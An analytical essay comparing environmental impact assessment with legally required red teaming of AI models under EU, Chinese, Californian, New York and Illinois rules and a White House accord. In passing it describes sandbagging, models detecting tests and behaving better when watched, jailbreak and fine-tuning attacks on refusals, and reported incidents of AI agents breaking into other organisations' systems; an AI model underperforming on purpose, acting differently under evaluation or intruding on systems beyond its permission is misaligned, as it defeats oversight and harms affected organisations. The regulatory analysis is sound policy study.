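# What the record of environmental impact assessment predicts for legally required AI red teaming

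## How environmental impact assessment works and why AI testing is compared with it

Environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study that the law requires before someone builds a mine, road, dam or other project likely to harm its surroundings. The resulting report, the environmental impact statement (EIS), forecasts the project's effects, compares the project with alternatives and proposes ways to limit the damage. A public authority then decides whether the project may go ahead. The United States began requiring these studies in 1970 and most of the world followed, so researchers have had five decades to measure how the requirement works in practice. Their findings are relevant to AI because some governments have begun to require developers of the most capable models to test them for dangerous behaviour and publish accounts of the testing.

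The American law, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), came out of a period of visible pollution. *NEPA at 50* (2020) recounts President Nixon's visit to Santa Barbara, California, in March 1969, after a blowout on a Union Oil platform. The act took effect on January 1, 1970. It declared an ambitious national environmental policy and, to enforce it, required federal agencies to publish a statement of the effects of their major actions. The Supreme Court later interpreted the act as imposing only procedural duties, so an agency that has properly studied a destructive project may still approve it. Other countries tended to copy the statement but not the policy, an irony that Morgan (2012), in *Environmental impact assessment*, traces to the writings of Lynton Caldwell, one of NEPA's architects. Morgan searched a database of environmental law in November 2011 and found that 191 of the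 193 UN member states, all but North Korea and South Sudan, had a national law or had signed an international agreement that referred to EIA. But a reference in a treaty is a weak commitment, and Morgan adds that some countries still did not routinely require EIA for major projects. In the United States, about 100,000 agency actions a year fall under NEPA, according to a congressional figure in the Environmental Law Institute's *NEPA Roundup*.

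### One assessment from start to finish

NEPA binds federal agencies, but it also covers a private company's plan to open a copper mine on federal land, because the company needs a federal permit.

An official first decides how much study the mine needs, a step called screening. Most federal actions go no further, either because the agency has exempted their whole category or because it concludes from a short preliminary assessment that their effects will not be "significant". If the company promises to line its waste ponds and reroute its trucks, the agency may issue a mitigated finding, meaning that the promised measures keep the effects below that threshold and no full statement is necessary.

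If the mine does need a full statement, the next step is scoping, which means deciding which effects to study, over what area, for how many years, and against which alternatives. These choices limit what the study can detect. A study that covers only the area inside the mine's fence will miss dead fish ten miles downstream, however good its chemical analysis is.

Next, consultants record the existing state of the place, perhaps with a year of stream samples and fish counts, and use models to forecast how acid will drain from the waste rock over the coming decades. They do the same, usually in less detail, for the alternatives, which include not digging at all. For each serious effect, they propose mitigation. Good practice is to avoid the harm if possible, otherwise reduce it, then restore the site, and finally offset any remaining harm elsewhere.

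The agency publishes a draft and invites comment from neighbours, tribes, other agencies and anyone else. It must answer the comments in the final statement. The agency then decides and records its reasons. Other countries run the comment stage differently. UN Environment's *Assessing Environmental Impacts* (2018), a review of legislation around the world, found that the public mostly takes part at scoping and review, and that laws differ on who "the public" is.

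The last stage is follow-up, when somebody checks whether the company lined the ponds and whether the stream stayed clean. Lawmakers have neglected this stage most often. UN Environment found that they have given it more attention in recent laws, but that most effort still goes into the period before the decision. It also found that officials and proponents treat the statement as an end product, when it ought to be a binding commitment.

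### Red teaming and the structure it shares

Red teaming means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the practice to a war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. American planners used red for the Soviet Union during the Cold War, and the National Security Agency used red teams to test classified computer systems in the 1980s. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, described AI red teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system".

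In a typical red-teaming exercise, testers get access to a model, sometimes in a version without its safeguards, and try to make it produce weapon instructions, working attack code or abusive text. The details vary widely. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) compared six exercises, five run by AI companies and one at the hacker conference DEF CON. Some organisers picked subject experts, others recruited crowds, and others used language models to attack language models. The choice of testers affected the findings. Crowd testers with limited time kept returning to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce, so harder kinds may have gone untested. Organisers published specific examples of bad behaviour for only half the exercises, though one released its full set of 38,961 attacks.

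Red teaming also produces a different kind of evidence from an environmental forecast. A successful attack proves that a flaw exists, but a failed search is weak evidence that there is none, because the result depends as much on the testers' time, skill and access as on the model. Still, the stages of the two processes correspond reasonably well.

| Stage of EIA | Nearest counterpart for an AI model |
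|---|---|
| Screening | Deciding whether the model is large or capable enough for the law to apply |
| Scoping | Choosing which threats to test for, and on which version |
| Forecasting | Red teaming and other tests of dangerous capabilities |
| Mitigation | Training the model to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, restricting access |
| Review and comment | Outside evaluators; the system card, the developer's published report on a new model |
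| Decision | Release, which the developer usually decides for itself |
| Follow-up | Monitoring of use, incident reports, fresh tests |

The comparison is weakest at the public comment and approval stages. A draft environmental impact statement is published before the decision, while a system card normally appears with the model, so the public can comment only on a product already in use. A mining company also needs someone else to approve the mine, whereas an AI developer approves its own release.

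In both processes, the party under assessment knows more than the regulator, usually pays for the assessment, and benefits from a mild finding. A mining company knows its ore body and drainage plan better than any official does. In most countries it hires the consultants who write the impact statement, and even in the United States, where the agency is responsible for the document, the applicant often pays for it. A mild finding brings the permit sooner. An AI developer holds the model and its training records, pays the red team through wages or contracts, and releases the model on schedule if the testers find nothing alarming. Selbst, in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), argued that impact assessment is best suited to situations like this, where the harms are hard to measure, the builders have the knowledge to estimate them but too little reason to do so,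 and the public has no other way of getting the estimate. The same conditions make the duty easy to evade, because a regulator who depends on the firm for information will struggle to notice what the firm has left out.

### Two accounts of what a duty to assess can do

The simplest view is that an assessment works by informing officials. If they learn that a proposed dam will kill salmon, for example, they pick another site. Ortolano and Shepard (1995) called this the technocratic paradigm and reported the standard criticism that it ignores politics. Legal Planet's *Can NEPA change agency decisionmaking?* (2025), a post on a blog by environmental law faculty at two Californian universities, describes the difficulty. Congress passed NEPA partly because it thought agencies did not care about the environment, and an agency that does not care may have little reason to change its plans when it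 reads that they will cause environmental harm.

In *Making Bureaucracies Think* (1984), Serge Taylor studied the Forest Service and the Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and levees. He argued that an environmental impact report matters less for what its readers learn than for whom the agency must hire to write it. An agency full of civil engineers cannot write a credible chapter on fish, so it has to hire fisheries scientists, most of whom entered the field because they value fish. These scientists then attend the meetings where projects are planned, and over the years the agency's culture shifts.

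Specialists with no power behind them would presumably lose most arguments. *The National Environmental Policy Act and Agency Policymaking* argued that bureaucracies by nature resist radical change, and that the public has to put pressure on them through the courts. Taylor's account requires both specialists inside the agency and pressure from outside. The agency's biologist gets a hearing because a weak chapter could lose a lawsuit. If the theory applies to AI, mandatory testing will do good to the extent that it puts people who care about the risks inside the companies and gives them outside allies whom management fears. Getting those people into the companies looks easier than giving them such allies.

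Scholars of organisations give a gloomier account. Michael Power, an accounting professor, argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors cannot inspect everything an organisation does, so they inspect its systems of control, and organisations respond by building systems that do well in audits. The audits then reassure people whether or not the underlying work has improved. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to laws against discrimination, and Selbst summarises the sequence she found. The law is vague about what compliance means, so employers set up visible structures such as diversity officers, personnel procedures and training sessions. Managers recast the law's purpose in terms they already use, talking about litigation risk or diversity's benefits to the business instead of discrimination. Eventually judges accept the structures as evidence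 of compliance, even where the workplace is no fairer than before. All of this can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Selbst saw most of the same steps in the "AI ethics" movement of the late 2010s, when technology companies appointed ethics officers, wrote checklists and treated moral questions as engineering ones.

Both accounts describe organisations turning a legal duty into their own routines, but they disagree about what remains of the duty afterwards. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan, whom Selbst sets against Edelman, found that privacy fared better inside companies once managers treated it as an ordinary business risk. The same law could also produce more than one result. Morgan lists six models of EIA that the political scientists Robert Bartlett and Priya Kurian had drawn from the literature, including "organizational politics" and "symbolic politics". The overall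 verdict from within the field has been lukewarm. Cashmore et al. (2004) ranked NEPA among the most influential policy innovations of the twentieth century but judged that EIA had still delivered less than it promised.

### Earlier attempts to carry the model over to algorithms

The comparison with AI predates the current laws by several years. In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the AI Now Institute, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) drew directly on the EIS to propose a process for public agencies that use software to make or guide decisions, such as those in policing or school admissions. Before acquiring a system, an agency would disclose its purpose and reach, assess its likely errors and biases, and plan how outside researchers could examine it once in use. The public would then comment, and people could challenge an inadequate assessment. The proposal was also meant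 to cover systems that an agency had not bought. Palantir, for example, gave its analytics platform to the New Orleans police free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been.

Canada's government instead adopted a questionnaire of around 60 questions, mostly multiple choice, whose score places a federal system in one of four risk levels. Selbst objects that fixed questions can only find problems their drafters had already thought of, and cites a satirical paper by Os Keyes and colleagues. The paper shows that an algorithm that selects elderly people to be processed into food can satisfy tests of fairness, accountability and transparency.

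Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2021) examined impact assessments in several fields and identified ten components common to all of them, including who assesses, who may see the result and who provides redress. It also points out that an "impact" is whatever the assessors have agreed to measure, which can differ from the harm that people suffer. In a hiring system, for example, unequal error rates are an impact, while the harm is that someone unfairly loses the chance of a job. A system can also do harm while working as specified. Accurate facial recognition can frighten people away from a protest, and no test of accuracy would detect that. The same worry applies to red teaming, where successful attacks are easy to count but their number may not reflect the harm people suffer.

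Selbst considered private firms rather than public agencies and was more pessimistic about what a law could force. In his account, impact assessment has two aims: to make builders consider harms early, and to leave a record from which regulators can learn. Firms can complete every page of an assessment without seriously considering harms, and only they know whether they have done so. Penalties for a missing assessment do not help much, since they can make firms produce a document but cannot guarantee its quality. The first aim therefore depends on firms having their own reasons to cooperate. The second can be met even with partial compliance, because a regulator can learn a good deal from an incomplete set of honest records. Selbst hopes that the more conscientious companies will eventually lead the others to improve.

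Selbst therefore disagrees with Reisman and colleagues about publicity. Reisman and colleagues consider public notice and comment the most important part of the process. Selbst thinks that secretive companies would respond to compulsory publication by writing vaguer documents. He would accept confidential oversight by a regulator if it produced franker ones, though he concedes that secrecy makes it easier for industry to capture the regulator. Both positions depend on a guess about how firms would behave.

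### Telling substance from ritual

Ritual compliance means meeting the form of a legal duty without serving its purpose. It is hard to detect from the document alone, because an organisation would produce a long, well-illustrated report whether or not it was serving that purpose. It is easier to detect by asking three questions.

1. Can someone else check the report's claims? No later measurement could refute the statement that effects on water quality will be "minor". A forecast that sulphate at a named gauging station will stay below a stated level can turn out wrong. For a model, the equivalent is to state which version the testers had, with what access, for how long, and how many of their attacks succeeded. Feffer and colleagues ask for most of this in a list of questions for organisers, including whether another team could reproduce the exercise.
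2. Can the result change the decision? It can only do so if it arrives while alternatives are still open and reaches someone with the authority to choose one. Majumdar and colleagues complain that AI companies mostly test what they have already built, whereas red teaming began as a challenge to plans that nobody had yet approved.
3. Does anyone look afterwards? Someone has to find out whether the promised safeguards went in, whether they worked, and what harm occurred anyway.

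An assessment that fails on all three counts is a ritual, however long it is. Partial failure is harder to judge. If Selbst is right about the value of records, a report that came too late to affect one release could still improve the rules for later ones, as long as its claims can be checked.

### Where the comparison could break

A second team can repeat an attack on an AI model in an afternoon, and automated testers can run thousands overnight, whereas nobody can build the same mine twice to check an EIA forecast. Checking should therefore be far easier for AI than it has ever been for EIA, as long as the developer gives outsiders the same version of the model and the same access that its own testers had. Easy repetition also helps a developer who wants a mild result, since it can run many variants of a test and report the most reassuring one.

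A dam stays roughly as its environmental impact statement described it, but developers retrain AI models after release, connect them to new tools and adjust their filters. A system card can thus describe a version that hardly anyone still uses. Users also find attacks that no tester had tried. Follow-up therefore matters more for AI models than for dams. It is perhaps also more useful, because developers can often fix a model within days if it runs on their own servers, though they cannot recall one that the public has downloaded.

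The third difference is that a language model may detect from an artificial scenario that it is in a test, and then behave better than it would in ordinary use. Environmental assessment has no equivalent problem, because a river does not become cleaner when a consultant samples it. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes produced statements during safety tests that it thought it was being tested. When detection improves a model's behavior, repeating the test is no longer a safeguard, because every repeat has the same bias. Testers would have to disguise the test well enough to avoid detection, or rely on evidence from real use, which is available only after the release decision.

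## What AI laws now require developers to test, disclose and have audited

NEPA combines a duty to study with a duty to publish, but legislators writing AI laws have mostly separated the two. The European Union requires developers to run adversarial tests on their most capable models and document the results. California and New York require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, but don't prescribe any test. Illinois also requires an outside auditor to compare the developer's conduct with its own documents. How much the environmental record can predict depends on which duty a law imposes. Fifty years of weak fish surveys suggest that tests required by law may also be weak. A law that only requires a company to describe its testing policy can fail earlier, because the company might not test at all.

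### Europe's duty to attack the model

The EU's AI Act of 2024 covers general-purpose models, which can do many unrelated tasks and power chatbots. Its rules for these models are strictest for those with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, whose failures could harm public health, safety or fundamental rights on a large scale. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate these models by state-of-the-art methods, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*).

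The article sets no number of testers, no minimum time, no date for the testing and no failure rate at which a developer has to keep a model off the market. The Act's preamble, which Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* reproduces, calls for evaluation "in particular" before a model first goes on the market, but a preamble only guides how courts read a law.

The specifics are in a voluntary Code of Practice published in July 2025. Companies may comply by other methods (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025), but *Article 55* requires a provider outside the Code to show the Commission an adequate alternative. Meta took that route in July 2025, when it announced that it would not sign.

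The Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists four risks that every signatory must consider: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of whole populations or important decision-makers. Testers must find out what the model can do at its most capable, so they must work at least as skilfully as a real wrongdoer would and give the model the tools that customers will give it. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test.

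The testers also attack the model's safeguards, which they can do by jailbreaking (finding prompts that get past its refusals) or by fine-tuning attacks (retraining it slightly until it stops refusing). How much of this they must do depends on the developer's argument for release. Refusals hardly matter if the developer argues that the model is too weak in virology to help anyone. But if the developer argues that the model is capable and will refuse, those refusals must be tested broadly and deeply enough to support the argument.

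The Code's rules on access go well beyond anything in the American state laws. Testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, as appropriate, its written reasoning and internal activations, along with past test results and relevant training data. They should also get enough computing power and engineering help to rerun a test spoiled by a software bug. The Code sets no fixed testing period, but gives at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. A developer that gave its testers five days would not automatically be in breach, but it would have to justify the shorter period.

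Signatories must also bring in qualified outside evaluators, with two exceptions. The first is when the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already been through the process. The second is when the developer searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, but could not appoint anyone qualified. In that case, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

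The developer must run the tests, but it makes that last decision itself, using acceptance criteria it wrote. This is the largest gap in the European scheme. Much of the rest depends on words such as "adequate" and "appropriate". The glossary defines best practice as what is "accepted amongst providers" of these models as the best way to assess and limit risk, so the companies help to set their own standard. For several steps, including the attacks on safeguards, signatories must meet a higher standard, the "state of the art".

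The Code has stronger rules on checking evaluations. Evaluations must be reproducible, and a developer can show this by having independent third parties repeat them or by giving the regulator the data and code. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the developer must also submit a report on the model's risks, tests and safeguards before release. The report goes to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, but the developer does not need the office's approval to release the model. The public gets a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce the risk, which is much less than the draft published under NEPA.

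### The Commission's first four months of enforcement

Article 55 has bound developers since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, the Commission can now demand documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

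The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, and providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Andreas Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers before the AI Office, describes the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, reported that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them.

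The Commission's language has been tougher than its actions. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier told a press briefing on September 11, after OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems, that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) noted that officials had not previously raised a recall in connection with specific incidents. In November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions, including how they had changed their risk assessments in response to the incidents. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports these questions and an open letter in which three civil society groups urged EU leaders to follow the information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market. The letter suggests that the Commission had so far used only its mildest powers.

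The groups also argued that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify those declarations. The EU started with little of that capacity. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 staff in the evaluation unit, or about one for each company that received a letter. Gao (2026), in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur on the Act, objected to the EU finding out that way. A regulator in that position can question companies but will have trouble telling whether their answers are complete.

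### China's examination

China also requires a test before release, with a numerical pass mark. The Interim Measures, which took effect in August 2023, require anyone offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could shape opinion or mobilise people to carry out a security assessment and file the algorithm with the authorities. The method comes from TC260-003, a technical document of February 2024, and the national standard GB/T 45654-2025 builds on it.

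Under the 2024 document, the developer or a contractor compiles a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks, then puts at least 1,000 of them to the model. At least 90 percent of the answers must be acceptable. The developer also keeps two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model should refuse and one that it should answer. When tested on at least 300 questions from each, the model must refuse at least 95 percent of those it should refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it should answer. The 5 percent limit stops a developer from passing by building a model that refuses everything. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials also question the models directly.

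This is the only scheme here with a test that a model can clearly fail, but it is closer to an examination than to red teaming. A tester working through a question bank can record a refusal and move on, whereas a red-teamer would rephrase the request and try again, perhaps fifty times. The developer also writes the questions, so the test shares the weakness that Selbst saw in Canada's fixed questionnaire. The 31 risks mostly concern political content, discrimination, commercial wrongdoing and the infringement of personal rights, and have little to do with the weapons and loss-of-control scenarios that worry European and American legislators.

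### California and New York: describing the testing

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows on January 1, 2027. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), a law firm's comparison of these laws with the one in Illinois, found their scope and substance very similar apart from Illinois's audit requirement. In all three states, the main duties fall on large developers, defined as companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than a set amount of computation.

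Such a developer must publish and follow a frontier AI framework, a document that sets out how it will assess and limit catastrophic risks. It must also publish a transparency report on its models and send state officials its assessments of catastrophic risk. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, California and Illinois count a risk as catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage. The model would also have to contribute to the incident in one of three ways: by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's or user's control. Mass manipulation, which is on the European list, is not included.

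A developer must explain how it handles the risk, but none of this requires it to red-team anything. If it relies on a written questionnaire, it can say so. A comparable EIA law would require a mining company to publish its policy on environmental studies and a summary of any study it did under that policy, but would not require it to do a study.

Two think tank reports defend this approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment, describes a dilemma for lawmakers. AI changes so quickly that early rules may entrench the wrong methods, but waiting leaves the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Companies hold most of the expertise, so they design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and public bodies gain powers to check the claims. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise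 Institute, also treats mandated transparency as the right starting point for a technology that moves faster than prescriptive rules can. This rationale is close to Selbst's second aim for impact assessment, which is to create a record regulators can learn from, and SB 53 could meet that aim without changing any model release.

These laws also require a company to comply with its own framework, which makes them stronger than they first appear. If a company's framework promises four weeks of attacks by outside specialists before each release, skipping them violates state law. But this duty also encourages companies to make vague promises that are hard to break, such as "appropriate testing", because each exact commitment adds a way to break the law. Ziosi and colleagues list the level of detail that frameworks need among the choices California still has to make while putting the law into practice.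 That choice may be the most important one, because every later check on the company starts from its framework.

### Illinois: an audit of the paperwork

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on July 6, 2026. It largely follows the California and New York laws, and adds the first U.S. requirement that frontier developers have outside audits. From January 1, 2028, a large developer must hire an independent third party to audit it every year.

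Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks "compliance with the requirements of this Section", meaning Section 10. That section requires developers to publish and follow a framework, issue transparency reports, and regularly send the state summaries of risks from their internal use of their models. It also bars them from making materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Levi and colleagues describe the audit as covering the Act's obligations, but it need not cover incident reporting or whistleblower protection, which are in other sections.

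Section 10 does not require a developer to test its models adversarially. The framework must describe how the developer "approaches" ten subjects, including the capability thresholds at which a model could become dangerous and the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards. A developer that wrote that it uses no third parties would arguably have described its approach. With each new model, the developer must summarise the risk assessments it made under its framework, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, even if none did.

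An audit can catch a developer departing from its own framework, but not a framework that requires too little. Suppose a framework's only test for biological risk is a multiple-choice quiz on laboratory methods. The developer gives each new model the quiz, records the score, has a senior manager sign the form and publishes a summary. An auditor could inspect the records, interview the manager and find full compliance, although nobody had tried to make the model help with a weapon. If the framework had instead required two weeks of expert red teaming and the developer had stopped after one, the same auditor should report a deviation.

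The Act does not forbid auditors from testing the model. It requires the developer to grant access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, and although the examples given are documents, the list is open-ended. An auditor could also justify testing by citing the ban on false statements. If a developer has announced that its model gives no meaningful help with nerve agents, the auditor could argue that the only way to check the statement is to test the model. The developer could reply that it believed the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds, which the Act accepts as a defence. Whether auditors test models will depend largely on what the first few decide is normal practice.

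The auditor's report must also include a detailed assessment of the developer's internal controls, including which senior people are responsible for them and whether those people have real power. Michael Power's account of auditing predicts this emphasis on systems of control rather than the work itself. Reviewing those systems can still be useful, because an auditor should notice if managers routinely overrule the safety team, and attacking the model would not reveal that.

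Illinois will begin requiring frameworks and audits on the same day in 2028, so the first auditors may be examining frameworks that are only months old, although any company that operates in California will already have one. A developer may also meet Illinois's requirements by following a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, provided that it also requires independent audits.

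The penalties are modest. Both law firms give the maximum as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company just above the revenue threshold, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is far less. The European maximum grows with turnover. An earlier text of the Illinois bill, the engrossed version of the General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, makes developers punishable for breaking their own frameworks.

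### The White House Accord as a voluntary counterpart

Federal law requires none of this. An executive order of June 2026 lets the government spend up to a month vetting the most advanced models for national security risks before release, but developers take part voluntarily, Newsday reported.

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's AI company signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers of oversight. Each company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside "auditor or evaluator" that assesses whether they work, and an independent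 board committee that receives the reports. The agreement creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) uses the same phrase to summarize the day's terms.

On paper, the Accord gives its outside reviewer a better question than Illinois gives its auditor. The Accord's reviewer is to assess whether the controls work, which depends on the model and the people around it, and an evaluator could reasonably test this by attacking the model. The Illinois auditor checks the company's records to see whether it complied with its own framework. But the Accord lets each company choose an auditor instead of an evaluator, and the follow-up commitments mention only an auditor. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model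 safety'*, lists the dates. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and aims to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline to finish their work.

### Which of these is a red-teaming mandate

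| Law or agreement | Who must comply | What they must do | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | Evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and document it | The AI Office; under the Code, the public may get a summary | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
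| China's Interim Measures | Public generative AI services that could influence opinion | Carry out a security assessment based on question banks | Internet regulators | Suspension of the service | August 2023 |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Publish and follow a framework; publish transparency reports | The public; state officials receive risk assessments | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
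| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same group | Much the same | Much the same | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027 |
| Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Much the same group | Much the same, plus an annual independent audit | The public and state officials, with redactions | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | January 2027; framework and audit from January 2028 |
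| White House Accord | Six signatory companies | Set up controls, an internal team, an outside auditor or evaluator, and board oversight | A committee of the company's board | None | Signed September 2026; first deadlines December 31, 2026 |

Strictly speaking, only Article 55 mandates red teaming, because it prohibits developers from putting a covered model on the market without adversarial testing. China's assessment is the next closest. It requires a test and a score, but a developer can meet it by asking the model prepared questions. The three state laws and the Accord require or encourage documents and reviews, which cover adversarial testing only if the company chooses to include it.

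The EU's red-teaming requirement applies to any company that offers a covered model in the EU, including American companies. If a company red-teams a model to meet that requirement and makes the testing part of its framework, it will have to summarise the results in its American transparency reports, and from 2028 an Illinois auditor can check that the testing took place. The company may have no legal duty to red-team a model it never offers in the EU.

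## Which projects and models escape full assessment

Most projects covered by an assessment law go no further than screening, so the rules on forecasts, alternatives and public comment never apply to them. Screening is therefore the first stage at which a mandate can lose force. In environmental law, an official usually decides whether a project needs a full assessment. AI laws mostly use fixed thresholds instead, such as the amount of computation used in training, and leave the remaining judgments to the developer.

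### How few projects get a full statement

Michael Gerrard, an American environmental lawyer, wrote in 2009 that federal agencies produced about 250 full statements and 20,000 shorter environmental assessments a year. Later official figures are lower. *Regulatory Impact Analysis for the Final Rule* (2020), by the Council on Environmental Quality, the White House office that oversees NEPA, gives about 176 final statements a year between 2010 and 2019 and more than 10,000 shorter assessments. It also estimates that agencies apply categorical exclusions about 100,000 times a year. These are standing exemptions for kinds of action that normally have no significant effect, such as drilling test holes to sample soil for a railway project. On these figures, about one federal action in 600 gets a full statement. Full statements have also become rarer. Nicholson (2025), in *2024 Annual NEPA Report*,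 counted 381 draft and final statements in 2015 and 221 in 2024.

The totals are rough because agencies do not routinely track exclusions or shorter assessments, as GAO, Congress's audit office, noted in 2014. GAO reported an official estimate that shorter assessments make up less than 5 percent of reviews, while the 2020 figures imply about 9 percent. *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) reports a similar share of exclusions from a count of actual documents. Of about 31,500 federal reviews involving energy, 91 percent were categorical exclusions.

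Counting projects exaggerates how much activity escapes full assessment, because exempt projects tend to be small. Between 2003 and 2005 the Forest Service approved 3,018 projects to thin, burn or otherwise treat vegetation. According to GAO, only 28 percent had an environmental assessment or a full statement, but those projects covered 3.4 million of the 6.3 million acres. The average exempt project was about a third the size of the average assessed one. Zapatka and Landau also found that larger solar projects were more likely to get a fuller review. So a high exclusion rate isn't evidence of evasion by itself, and it matters less than where the exemption threshold is set and who can change it.

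US policy has been moving towards exempting more projects from full assessment. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026) advises agencies to consider whether one of more than 2,000 existing exclusions applies before they begin a longer study. A category qualifies for exclusion if its projects "normally" have no significant environmental effect. The guidance interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not", so a category can qualify even if some of its projects do serious harm. Officials are supposed to identify those projects by looking for "extraordinary circumstances" at the site, but under the guidance, finding one does not by itself rule out the exclusion. Congress can also write an exclusion directly into law. The Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National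 Environmental Policy Act* (2025) explains that nobody then has to show that the category has a low impact.

### The mitigated finding and the tourniquet effect

A project that fits no exclusion can still avoid a full environmental impact statement. Greczmiel, an official of the Council on Environmental Quality, described the review sequence in testimony to Congress. A hypothetical quarry on federal land illustrates it.

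In its environmental assessment, the agency finds two effects that might be significant: dust would drift onto a school, and the pit would drain a marsh where rare frogs breed. The company offers to water its haul road in dry weather and to move the pit 300 yards. The agency decides that neither effect would be significant under the revised plan and issues a mitigated finding, which ends the review. Truck noise, night lighting and a slow fall in the water table were each a little below the threshold, so nobody studies them further or asks whether they are significant together.

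Gerrard called the incentive behind this the "tourniquet effect", because proponents remove the one or two effects that would trigger a full statement. On the favourable reading, the law has worked, because the company moved its pit away from the frogs' marsh to avoid the long process of a full statement. Statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took a median of 3.5 years. A full statement might have achieved less, since it only requires the agency to study the damage.

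The unfavourable reading is that the agency has accepted a promise of mitigation in place of a full study. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) complained that agencies do not always carry out their mitigation plans, and may not monitor the results or publish the monitoring they do. *Impact mitigation in environmental impact assessment* (Tinker, Cobb and colleagues, 2005) found that half the measures proposed in 40 planning applications in England never became legal conditions or obligations. The Council on Environmental Quality tried to tighten American practice with guidance in 2011, but has since withdrawn its *Memorandum for Heads of Federal Departments and Agencies* on the subject.

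The right reading probably depends on the kind of promise. Once the company has dug the pit 300 yards away, keeping the marsh safe from it takes no further effort, and anyone can see where the pit is. But watering a road on every dry day for twenty years requires a manager who keeps paying for it after the agency has stopped checking.

An unverified promise can also exempt later projects. The 2026 guidance lets agencies cite past mitigated findings as grounds for a new categorical exclusion. If ten quarries received such findings because their pits stayed clear of marshes, the agency may exempt future quarries that meet the same condition. This is sensible if the ten quarries proved harmless. But the guidance suggests checking what happened afterwards only where data are available, and states that it creates no duty to collect any, so the agency could rely on ten forecasts that nobody checked.

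### Splitting a project, or sizing it to fit

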